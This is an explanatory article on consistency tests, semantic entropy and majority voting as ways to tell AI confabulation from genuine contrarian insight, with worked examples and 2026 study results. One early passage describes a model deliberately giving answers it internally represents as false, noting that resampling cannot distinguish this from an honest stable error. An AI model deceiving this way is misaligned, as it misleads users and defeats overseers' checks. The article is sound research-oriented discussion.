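# Consistency and semantic-entropy tests for telling AI confabulation from genuine insight

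## What the tests try to tell apart

Consistency tests judge an AI system's answer when nobody has the right answer to compare it with. The tester repeats the question, rewords it, asks follow-up questions or examines the numbers inside the system, and checks whether the answer stays consistent. Researchers built these tests mainly to catch factual mistakes by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tests are hardest to use when a model contradicts the experts, because asking an expert, the usual check, is then no longer neutral.

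Suppose an astrophysicist asks a model about a textbook result in her field, that computer simulations of galaxies reproduce how real galaxies built up heavy elements over cosmic time. The model answers that the agreement is an artefact. Astronomers estimate a galaxy's heavy elements from lines in its spectrum, using conversion formulas called calibrations, and the model claims the simulations match only because the simulators mixed calibrations across galaxies at different distances. The answer is fluent and specific, and it might be right. To find out, she would have to redo the comparison under several calibrations and perhaps run new simulations.

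This example is close to a real case. A post that spread on X in November 2026 claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The first on the list was nearly the same objection, raised against a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, found the paper's claim of agreement perhaps generous but backed by evidence. Torrey also noted that Claude's proposed correction relied on one calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 supposed errors are the AI's own mistakes.

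Torrey could judge the objection quickly because he already knew the paper. Mathematicians are often better placed to check a claim. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes running a few dozen published papers past an AI, which flagged a mistake in five of them. Castillo-Ramirez checked each flag himself, and all five were real. If someone shows him that a lemma fails for n = 2, he can verify it in a few minutes, and it hardly matters whether the model would repeat the claim. The astrophysicist has no such counterexample to check, but she can examine the model.

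### Why one question gets several answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes the next probabilities from the longer text, so an early token affects all the later ones. A number called the random seed determines the picks, so the same model can give a different answer to the same question when the seed changes.

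A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, those become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

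Near temperature zero, almost any model will repeat almost any answer, so a report of stability means little without the temperature and the number of samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, while Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew fifteen at temperature 0.5. Even ten samples can mislead, because a model that gives a certain wrong answer nine times in ten will give it in all ten independent samples about 35% of the time.

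Answers about scientific claims also vary in this way. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. They used the free ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, so neither was a leading model of 2026. According to *ChatGPT dă răspunsuri contradictorii și greșite la ipoteze științifice* (Scarlat, 2026), a Romanian newspaper report on the study, the ten answers agreed in only 73% of cases. Cicek, quoted in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), said some hypotheses drew five answers of "true" and five of "false". A user who asked about one of those hypotheses only once would have received a definite verdict, with no sign that ChatGPT gave the opposite answer half the time.

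### Four kinds of answer

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that the answer is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes gives that answer and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant.

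A model can also be wrong in the same way every time. It may have learned a common misconception from its training data, picked up a faulty style of reasoning in training, or applied a habit in a setting where it does not fit. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the paper, lists all of these systematic errors among the failures that the semantic-entropy test will not catch.

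The same list includes deliberate deception, in which a model gives a false answer although its internal states represent that answer as false, for instance because training rewarded the falsehood. From outside, this can look exactly like a systematic error. Tan and colleagues define a "self-consistent error" purely by outputs, as a case where the greedy answer is wrong and all fifteen samples mean the same thing as that answer. A deliberate falsehood that the model repeats every time meets this definition, and so does an honest misconception.

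The astrophysicist hopes for a genuine insight rather than any of these three failures. A contrarian conclusion is an AI answer that contradicts what most experts on the question believe. It is a genuine insight if it is true and the model reached it on good grounds, not by luck. One of Castillo-Ramirez's flags comes close. He asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check his 2023 paper, and the model correctly identified a faulty step in the proof of a theorem, which misdescribed the kernels of certain maps. His co-author had privately noticed the same problem some months before. Good grounds matter because a model that answers almost at random will sometimes contradict the experts and be right, but that is no reason to trust its next contradiction.

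Other writers use the same words differently. In clinical psychology, confabulation means a false account that a person produces to fill a gap in memory, without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, start from that clinical sense and nearly reverse the 2024 definition, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They define a confabulation as a confident answer that stays wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. They call an error a semantic illusion if some such change corrects it.

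Farquhar and colleagues (2024) define confabulation by whether the model's answer varies, while Kim and colleagues (2026) define it by whether the model ever gives the right answer. The model's answers about sotorasib vary and are sometimes correct, so they count as confabulation under the 2024 definition and as a semantic illusion under the 2026 one. A misconception that the model repeats word for word is a confabulation only under the 2026 definition. Consistency tests measure variation, so the 2024 definition is the useful one for them.

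"Hallucination" is broader than either and covers nearly every way a model can be wrong. Kim and colleagues examined the text-model papers with that word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. So a detector advertised for hallucinations may target confabulations, stable errors or answers in which the model openly admits doubt.

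### Rows and columns

An answer is stable if its meaning stays the same when the tester repeats the question or changes it in ways that should not matter. Stable and unstable answers can each be true or false, which gives four cases.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Asked which country has fado as its national music, a model names Portugal every time. | A model whose training texts repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains gives the myth every time. |
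| **Unstable** | Asked for the target of Sotorasib, a model happens to give KRAS G12C, but other samples give G12D. | Asked for the function of the protein STARD10, a model gives a different function in each sample. |

The brain myth is an illustration. The other three examples come from Farquhar and colleagues, who got the fado and STARD10 answers from LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model released in 2023. In different answers, the model described STARD10, which transfers lipids, as a regulator of a growth pathway, the cell's skeleton, meiotic recombination or lipid metabolism.

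A consistency test shows which row an answer belongs in, but the astrophysicist also wants to know the column. If Claude repeats its objection about calibrations in all fifteen samples, she learns that the answer belongs in the top row, which includes well-founded knowledge, systematic errors and deliberate falsehoods. A model that answered "true" to every hypothesis in Cicek's study would be perfectly consistent, yet wrong about every false one. The real models leaned toward answering "true", and Scarlat reports that ChatGPT correctly identified 16.4% of the false hypotheses.

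The bottom row is just as mixed. The two sotorasib answers come from the same model and question, so their disagreement marks the question as risky but doesn't show which answer is wrong. A tester who discards every unstable answer discards the correct one, G12C, along with G12D. A model may also give the right answer only rarely. Kim and colleagues gave two small open models thirty rewordings of short factual questions. Among questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly under at least one rewording, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results don't show whether a new and correct scientific idea would appear as rarely, but the definition of a genuine insight doesn't require it to be stable.

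Sorting answers by meaning also takes judgement. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 in some samples and only to 1998 in others. Farquhar and colleagues' software counted these as two meanings and predicted a confabulation, although the answers do not conflict. Answers about galaxy calibrations contain several claims and qualifications, so whether two of them match is far more open to dispute than whether two dates do.

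### The inference from stable to true

Someone who trusts an answer because it survived a consistency test is relying on an argument, usually an unspoken one. Written out, it runs:

1. Arbitrary answers vary under irrelevant changes.
2. Grounded answers do not vary under irrelevant changes.
3. This answer does not vary under irrelevant changes.
4. So this answer is not a confabulation.
5. So this answer is true.

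Step 4 follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, given what Farquhar and colleagues mean by "arbitrary". With a finite number of samples, though, it holds only with some probability, as the model that repeats its mistake nine times in ten shows. Premise 3 is a measurement, and it is only as good as the range of changes the tester tried. An answer may stay the same across fifty new seeds but change the first time the question is reworded.

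Premise 2 supports the inference from "this answer varies" to "this answer has no good grounds". Step 4 does not use that inference, but rejecting a contrarian answer for being unstable depends entirely on it. Premise 2 is easily misread as the stronger claim that answers which do not vary are grounded. Systematic errors would make that claim false.

Moving from step 4 to step 5 requires a separate claim, that an answer which is not a confabulation is also neither a systematic error nor a deliberate falsehood. Resampling does not test this. Tan and colleagues dispute the assumption, which they identify behind many published error detectors, that consistent outputs are more likely to be correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that Ding (2026) likewise found that agreement is not accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues never claimed the step for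 their own method, which they say does not guarantee factuality. Anyone who takes the step needs evidence of how often stable answers are right on similar questions.

### How researchers score a test

Most experiments on these tests report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

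Suppose a test scores five answers for suspicion, giving higher scores for more variation. Three wrong answers score 1.4, 0.9 and 0, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2, which makes six pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answers at 1.4 and 0.9 each outrank both right ones, which gives four correctly ordered pairs, and the wrong answer at 0 outranks neither. The AUROC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, here 4/6, or about 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, their measure of how far resampled answers spread over different meanings, which means the test ordered roughly four pairs in five correctly.

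The wrong answer with a score of 0 is a stable error. Without it the AUROC would be 1, and if it were the only wrong answer, the AUROC would be 0. The test is the same in all these cases and only the mix of errors changes, so an AUROC applies only to a particular model and set of questions.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. In the example, three answers score below 0.6, and two of them are true. If the set contained a hundred copies of each wrong answer, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but only two of the 102 answers scoring below 0.6 would be true, about 2%. The astrophysicist needs to know what share of low-scoring contrarian claims in her own field are true. Researchers can compute an AUROC only where they have an answer key, so many published values come from trivia and textbook questions. A stable answer to one of those questions may be right far more often than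 a stable claim that contradicts the experts.

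## How semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers to one question spread over different meanings. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings or more evenly among them. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues published the main test of it in *Nature* a year later.

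Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome. It is low when one outcome has nearly all the probability and high when many are about equally likely. With text, it is hard to decide what counts as an outcome. If every distinct string of words is one, then "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three outcomes, and entropy can be high because the phrasing varies, even when the model almost always answers Paris. Farquhar and colleagues call this version naive entropy. When they asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants, the model kept naming the industrial sector in different words, and naive entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation while semantic entropy did not.

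### From ten answers to one number

The tester asks the model a question x about ten times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. For each answer s, the software records P(s | x), the probability that the model produces exactly those words, which is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.

The software then groups the answers by meaning. Sentence A entails sentence B if B must be true whenever A is, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. A separate language model checks for entailment. It is given the question along with the answers, because the word "Paris" entails nothing until one knows that it answers "What is the capital of France?". The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new group.

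The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its group:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over the answers s in group c

Ten samples rarely cover everything the model might write, so these sums do not add up to one, and the software divides each of them by their total. Semantic entropy is then:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), over the meanings c

Suppose three sampled answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The two Paris answers add up to 0.7. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives 0.875 for Paris and 0.125 for Lyon, so the semantic entropy is 0.38 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The same calculation on the three separate strings gives 0.90 nats.

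For models whose companies do not reveal token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues propose discrete semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the answers as its probability. If ten answers split seven, two and one over three meanings, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The terms of the sum are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.80 nats.

| How ten answers split over meanings | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
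|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

The score is the same whichever group of answers is correct. A split of seven, two and one gives 0.80 whether the seven are right or the single dissenting answer is a correct discovery.

The version that uses probabilities handles long answers poorly because it multiplies the probabilities of their tokens. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35, while an answer of a hundred such tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. They concede that this correction, called length normalisation, has little theoretical justification. The discrete version does not use it and performed about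 as well in their tests.

The highest possible score also rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five answers to 2.30 for ten. The benchmark *HalluScan* (2026) removes this dependence by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which turns 0.80 nats for ten answers into 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A misconception that a post-trained model confidently repeats in all ten answers scores zero, so the formula does not support *HalluScan*'s description of low semantic entropy as suggesting "factual grounding".

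### Deciding which answers mean the same

Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. The two-way rule caused the false alarm over BSkyB's launch date. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so the answers went into separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the samples, two with the full date and one with the year. If those three were the whole sample, the discrete entropy would be 0.64 nats. Naive entropy made the right prediction here. The researchers add that in some contexts a date and a year are different answers, so no fixed rule would suit every question.

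Answers about galaxy calibrations would have this problem constantly. One sample may say that the simulators mixed calibrations, and another may say the same and add that one of the calibrations is unreliable. The longer answer entails the shorter one, but not vice versa. As a model gives more detail, each answer more often contains something the others lack, so the entropy rises even if the model's position stays the same. A tester who rejects high-entropy answers would reject some well-founded objections just because they are detailed.

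Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard tools for comparing answers, running each on 1,000 pairs. Entailment models gave a mean similarity of only 0.29 to pairs in which both answers were correct but one was much longer, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. These models can therefore register disagreement where there is none. General sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, can miss real disagreement. They gave a mean similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer and a copy in which only the key fact was different.

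Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on several answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each question. During training, they treated correct answers to the same question as equal in meaning, and correct and incorrect answers as different. Using this encoder in existing methods improved the result in 120 of 126 test settings, and the best combination reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Treating all correct answers as equivalent is reasonable for questions about capitals and dates, but two correct criticisms of an astrophysics paper can make entirely different points.

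Another option is to score how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting answers into strict groups, so that a year and a full date can count as close. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe several such methods in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* and report that these methods detect confabulations better than plain semantic entropy but are sensitive to the choice of similarity measure.

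### Results on short questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model. The five tasks were trivia questions, general-knowledge questions written from Wikipedia passages, life-science questions, real Google queries and elementary arithmetic problems. The six open models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. For each task, each model answered 400 questions with one sentence per question at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference. The researchers then drew ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and used their semantic entropy to predict whether the first answer was wrong.

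| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | The spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "True" when it sees its answer next to other answers it sampled | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | The spread of the answers over wordings | 0.691 |
| Supervised classifier | The model's internal activations, with a training set of right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

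Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The classifier did worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. This matters for contrarian claims because nobody has a collection of similar claims with known answers to train it on.

These AUROC values count every wrong answer, including the systematic errors that semantic entropy cannot catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also conclude that confabulations are a principal kind of error in these models, because the classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it can learn to spot other kinds. That conclusion is less secure, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per task and may have been weak. The researchers also withheld the passages that contain the answers, since the models made too few mistakes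 to study when given them, and a model without the passage may guess more often.

The way answers were marked limits what the astrophysicist can conclude from the result. GPT-4 accepted an answer only if it meant the same as the reference, so a true answer that contradicted the reference would have counted as an error. If the model gave that answer in only a few samples, the high entropy would have raised the AUROC, so a benchmark of this kind rewards a test for flagging a true insight that the model reaches only occasionally.

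### Splitting an argument into claims

A contrarian conclusion usually comes with a page of argument, and the tester cannot simply generate the page again and compare. Two biographies of the same person may agree on every fact, yet one describes her family where the other describes her career. To get round this, Farquhar and colleagues break the text into claims and test each claim separately. They tried the procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false by hand. The procedure has five steps:

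1. A language model lists the separate factual claims in the text.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim would answer, without giving the answer away.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the text that came before the claim in its prompt.
4. The software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
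5. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

The grouping rule was looser here. Two answers counted as equal in meaning if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would be grouped together. GPT-4 also often replied that the information was unknown. If more than half of the answers were like this, the researchers set the entropy to its maximum, since identical refusals would otherwise look like agreement.

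Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on these claims than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, and higher than a version of P(True). However, after each method had removed the most suspect fifth of the claims, those that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate than those semantic entropy kept. The test used only 150 claims from a single model. It shows that the procedure can work on paragraphs, but biographies are lists of facts that barely depend on each other.

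The steps of an argument depend on each other. The objection about galaxy calibrations contains at least three claims: that the simulators used different calibrations at different distances, that a single calibration would shift the observed values, and that the shift is large enough to destroy the agreement. Each claim needs its own questions, and Farquhar and colleagues found that writing good questions was the main source of error in their procedure. "By how much would the observed values change under one calibration?" allows the answer "hardly at all", whereas "Why is the agreement an artefact?" assumes the conclusion, so answers to it may agree only because they all start from that premise.

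The tester should also report each step's score separately, because an average over a whole argument can hide its weakest step. Farquhar and colleagues average over questions about one claim, which is harmless. But if five steps of an argument score 0 and a sixth scores 1.09, the average is only 0.18, although the argument may fail without the sixth.

### Claims that follow an earlier fabrication

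In a long answer, an early mistake can also lower the semantic entropy of later ones. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had four small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) write long factual answers, and used Claude with web search to check every claim. When an answer contained several false claims in a row, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later ones than on the first. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were 10,900 later false claims and 2,858 first ones, so the test gave weaker warnings for most of the false claims.

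Chakrabarti's explanation is that once a model writes something false, it builds on it. The models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the start of the first false claim, but half of that rise disappeared within one token. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that mixed true and false claims, the next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. Part of that gap may come from topics the model knows little about, since false claims would cluster on those even if the model didn't build on them.

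Chakrabarti's method of computing semantic entropy leaves room for another explanation of the 28–34% drop. The models wrote 25 fresh answers to each original prompt, and an entailment model judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score is the entropy of those three verdicts. Each fresh answer started from the prompt, without the earlier false claim, so the model could not simply have been repeating its own text. But a claim late in a long answer is often a detail that most fresh answers never mention. If 24 of the 25 don't mention it and one supports it, the entropy is only 0.17 nats, even though the model has hardly confirmed the claim. Asking directly about the claim, as in the biography test, would make every answer address it.

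The two studies also restart the model at different points. Farquhar and colleagues put the preceding text back into the prompt, so GPT-4 resumed from the middle of its biography, whereas Chakrabarti's models began again from the start. It makes sense to do both when testing an argument. Suppose Claude invented the claim that the simulators mixed calibrations. If the tester restarts it just after that sentence, Claude may conclude every time that the agreement is an artefact, because that conclusion follows from the text already in the prompt. Restarting from the original question allows the invented claim to change too. If a conclusion is stable from the middle but not from the start, its stability depends on the earlier steps, which the tester should check next.

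However, varied answers when the model restarts from the beginning are weak evidence against a conclusion. A correct argument may depend on an unusual first step that appears in only one sample out of ten, after which the rest follows reliably. Restarting from the middle can reveal that reliability, which restarting from the beginning would hide. Chakrabarti did not compare the two starting points or study chains of reasoning, so the case for using both starting points rests on this argument and still needs an experiment.

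### Fewer samples and newer models

Drawing ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, especially if every claim in an argument has six questions. Drawing fewer makes the discrete version unreliable. If a model is split evenly between two meanings, two sampled answers will have the same meaning half the time, and the discrete entropy will then be zero.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, address this with Bayesian estimation. They start with a belief about how the probability might be divided among the meanings, update it after each answer, and report the expected entropy under the updated belief. If there are only two possible meanings and every division between them is equally likely beforehand, the expected entropy is 0.46 nats after two matching answers and 0.25 after ten. The discrete version gives zero in both cases, meaning no uncertainty.

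The full method also uses token probabilities. If the model produces the exact words "It's Paris" with probability 0.2, then the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.2. The method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. On average it needed 59% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. Other researchers have reduced the computation further with probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations.

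Ciosek and colleagues also ran a comparison on models newer than those in the *Nature* study, the most recent being Mistral Small 24B, from January 2025. The table averages their results over four sets of trivia, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, with five samples per question.

| Model | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian version | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
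| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 24B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy does about equally well on all three models. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, does worse than guessing on Llama 2 but almost as well as semantic entropy on Mistral Small. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and suggested it might become competitive for very capable models. The three models here cannot establish a trend because they differ in size, maker and date, and all are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. But semantic entropy's large lead in 2024 may not carry over to those newer models.

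### How the marking changes the results

All these AUROC values also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were right. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, while Farquhar and colleagues used a language model as judge (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026).

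They ranked 14 measures of uncertainty on standard question sets, first using an average of several judge models and then using whichever marking rule most favoured each measure. Plain semantic entropy ranked in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons with the averaged judges and in 33.3% with the most favourable rule. For answer length, which they included as a crude measure of uncertainty, the share rose from 31% to 56%. A researcher who can choose the marking rule can therefore make even answer length look like a good detector. With the averaged judges, length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three in 56% of comparisons, more often than any other measure.

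If the marker gets a share p of the labels wrong at random, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2p) + p. With 10% wrong labels, 0.79 falls to about 0.73. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 in the same way, so their ranking doesn't change. Errors that affect some kinds of answer more than others are worse because they can change the ranking. For example, a word-overlap rule that marks long correct answers as wrong raises the AUROC of any measure that gives long answers higher uncertainty scores.

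Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04 with a single judge model, and that averaging over four judges roughly halves it. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 on one set of questions, typical of the Bayesian version's advantage at five samples, therefore means little. The 0.09 lead that Farquhar and colleagues found is more convincing because it is an average over 30 combinations, and they also checked GPT-4's marking against human judgement.

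Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using, where possible, tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. Those tasks would also be fairer to contrarian answers, since a program can check a proof or run code without relying on what experts expected.

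## Self-consistency voting and correct answers in the minority

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread, while self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses one of them. The tester has the model reason step by step before it answers, samples several chains of reasoning, and takes the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

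Self-consistency voting assumes that correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while errors lead to different ones. A maths problem may have several valid solutions that all end at the same number, but a slip can happen at any line and produce many different wrong numbers. This assumption is a weaker version of premise 2 of the argument from stable to true, that grounded answers do not vary under irrelevant changes. The right answer need not appear in every sample, as long as it appears more often than any single wrong answer.

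Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that no rule beats a majority vote on average if all the voters are equally accurate and are independent of each other once the right answer is fixed. They count repeated samples from one model as such voters. The samples are equally accurate, but they are independent only once the model's probabilities for that particular question are fixed, and those probabilities may favour a wrong answer.

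### Three votes

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 30% and four wrong answers with probabilities of 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. Any one sample is probably wrong, yet the right answer is the most common, so a large enough vote returns it. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a lower limit on how likely that is. If the right answer has probability p₁, the wrong ones have smaller probabilities p₂, p₃ and so on, and the tester draws N samples, then:

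P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), over the wrong answers k

In this example, the formula guarantees a chance of at least 96% with 400 samples. With 100 samples the true chance is roughly 85%, so a vote between answers that are almost equally common can need far more than the ten samples of a typical semantic-entropy test.

Now suppose the right answer still appears in 30% of samples, but one wrong answer appears in 45%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 400 samples is right less than 0.3% of the time, because adding samples makes the 45% answer more likely to win.

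In the third case, the right answer has a probability of 2%, and the wrong answer still has a probability of 45%. The chance that 100 samples contain the right answer at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance that it ties with or beats the 45% answer is below one in a trillion. The tester will very probably sample the right answer, then discard it by following the vote.

A new and difficult idea can easily end up in the minority. If an argument depends on four hard-to-find steps, and the model finds each of them 40% of the time, the complete argument appears in about 2.6% of samples, even though each step may be well grounded, whereas a tempting mistake may take only one wrong step. So premise 2 is false as a general rule. A well-grounded answer can still vary with the random seed, because the model does not always find the grounds.

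Some variants of self-consistency collect more than one answer from each chain. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model rank several answers in each response and then applies election rules such as instant-runoff voting. That could save a correct answer that ranks second in many chains, but it would do little for an idea that doesn't appear in most chains.

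### The limit set by the most common answer

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result behind these examples in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a set of problems converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is right. On the other problems that the model sometimes solves, the chance that the right answer appears among the samples rises to one, but the chance that the vote picks it falls to zero.

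The proof relies mainly on the law of large numbers. As the number of samples grows, the frequency of each answer converges to the model's probability for it, so the winner of the vote converges to the model's most probable answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a separate proof.

Bay and Yearick measured the gap in practice using samples that other researchers had released. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, attempted each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times at temperature 0.8. In another, the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted grade-school word problems up to 10,000 times each.

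| Model and problems | One sample is right | The vote is right | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, competition maths | about 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, grade-school maths | 77% | 87% | 100% |

On the competition problems, the vote reached its 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly changed. The last column probably overstates what the models can do, because the marking covers only the final answer. Many answers in school and competition maths are small whole numbers, so a weak model with 256 attempts will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. Such a lucky answer would not be a genuine insight, even if it were new.

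The same data show how much errors scatter. The small model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the competition problems, yet its most common answer was right on 45%. On the 25% that make up the difference, the right answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong votes were divided among different answers. The assumption behind self-consistency holds for those problems but fails for the 43% on which the right answer appeared among the samples and lost.

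### Voting on whether an argument is wrong

Claude's objection to the galaxy paper is a verdict on someone else's argument, and voting is weak at such verdicts because most samples, like most readers, miss a subtle flaw in a proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that majority voting over repeated verdicts was basically ineffective at grading olympiad proofs. It proposes rejecting a proof if any one of several checks finds an error, and this worked better as the researchers ran more checks.

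That rule depends on the reported errors being mostly real. The paper reports that they were, since the models usually gave sound reasons before pointing to an error. Durrett's account of the 872 supposed errors in astrophysics suggests that the same rule would fail badly there. If a model raises a false objection to a sound paper in 5% of its readings, twenty readings have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

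In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models checked maths solutions that the researchers had altered. With majority voting, the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 76.30% to 32.04% on one of the questions about these solutions. The paper's explanation is that when a model applies a wrong rule consistently, the vote confirms its mistake. If the verdicts were a plain "valid" or "invalid", this explanation is incomplete. An average accuracy of 76% would then mean that the model is right more than half the time on at least 52% of the solutions, and a large vote would get all of those right. A fall to 32% suggests that something besides the counting changed, such as the way the model produced its verdicts.

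### How often overruling the vote does harm

A majority vote can reject a right answer, so a tester might want to overrule it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured the gains and losses from doing so. They gave 150 recent competition maths questions to three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking) and took a majority vote over 16 responses. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared among the responses in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57% of wrong votes, none of the responses was right, so no method of choosing among them could have helped.

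Ma and Zhang then collected eight further answers and replaced the voted answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They counted separately how often this corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right one with a wrong one. Their most useful source of new answers was running programs that the same model had written to calculate the result.

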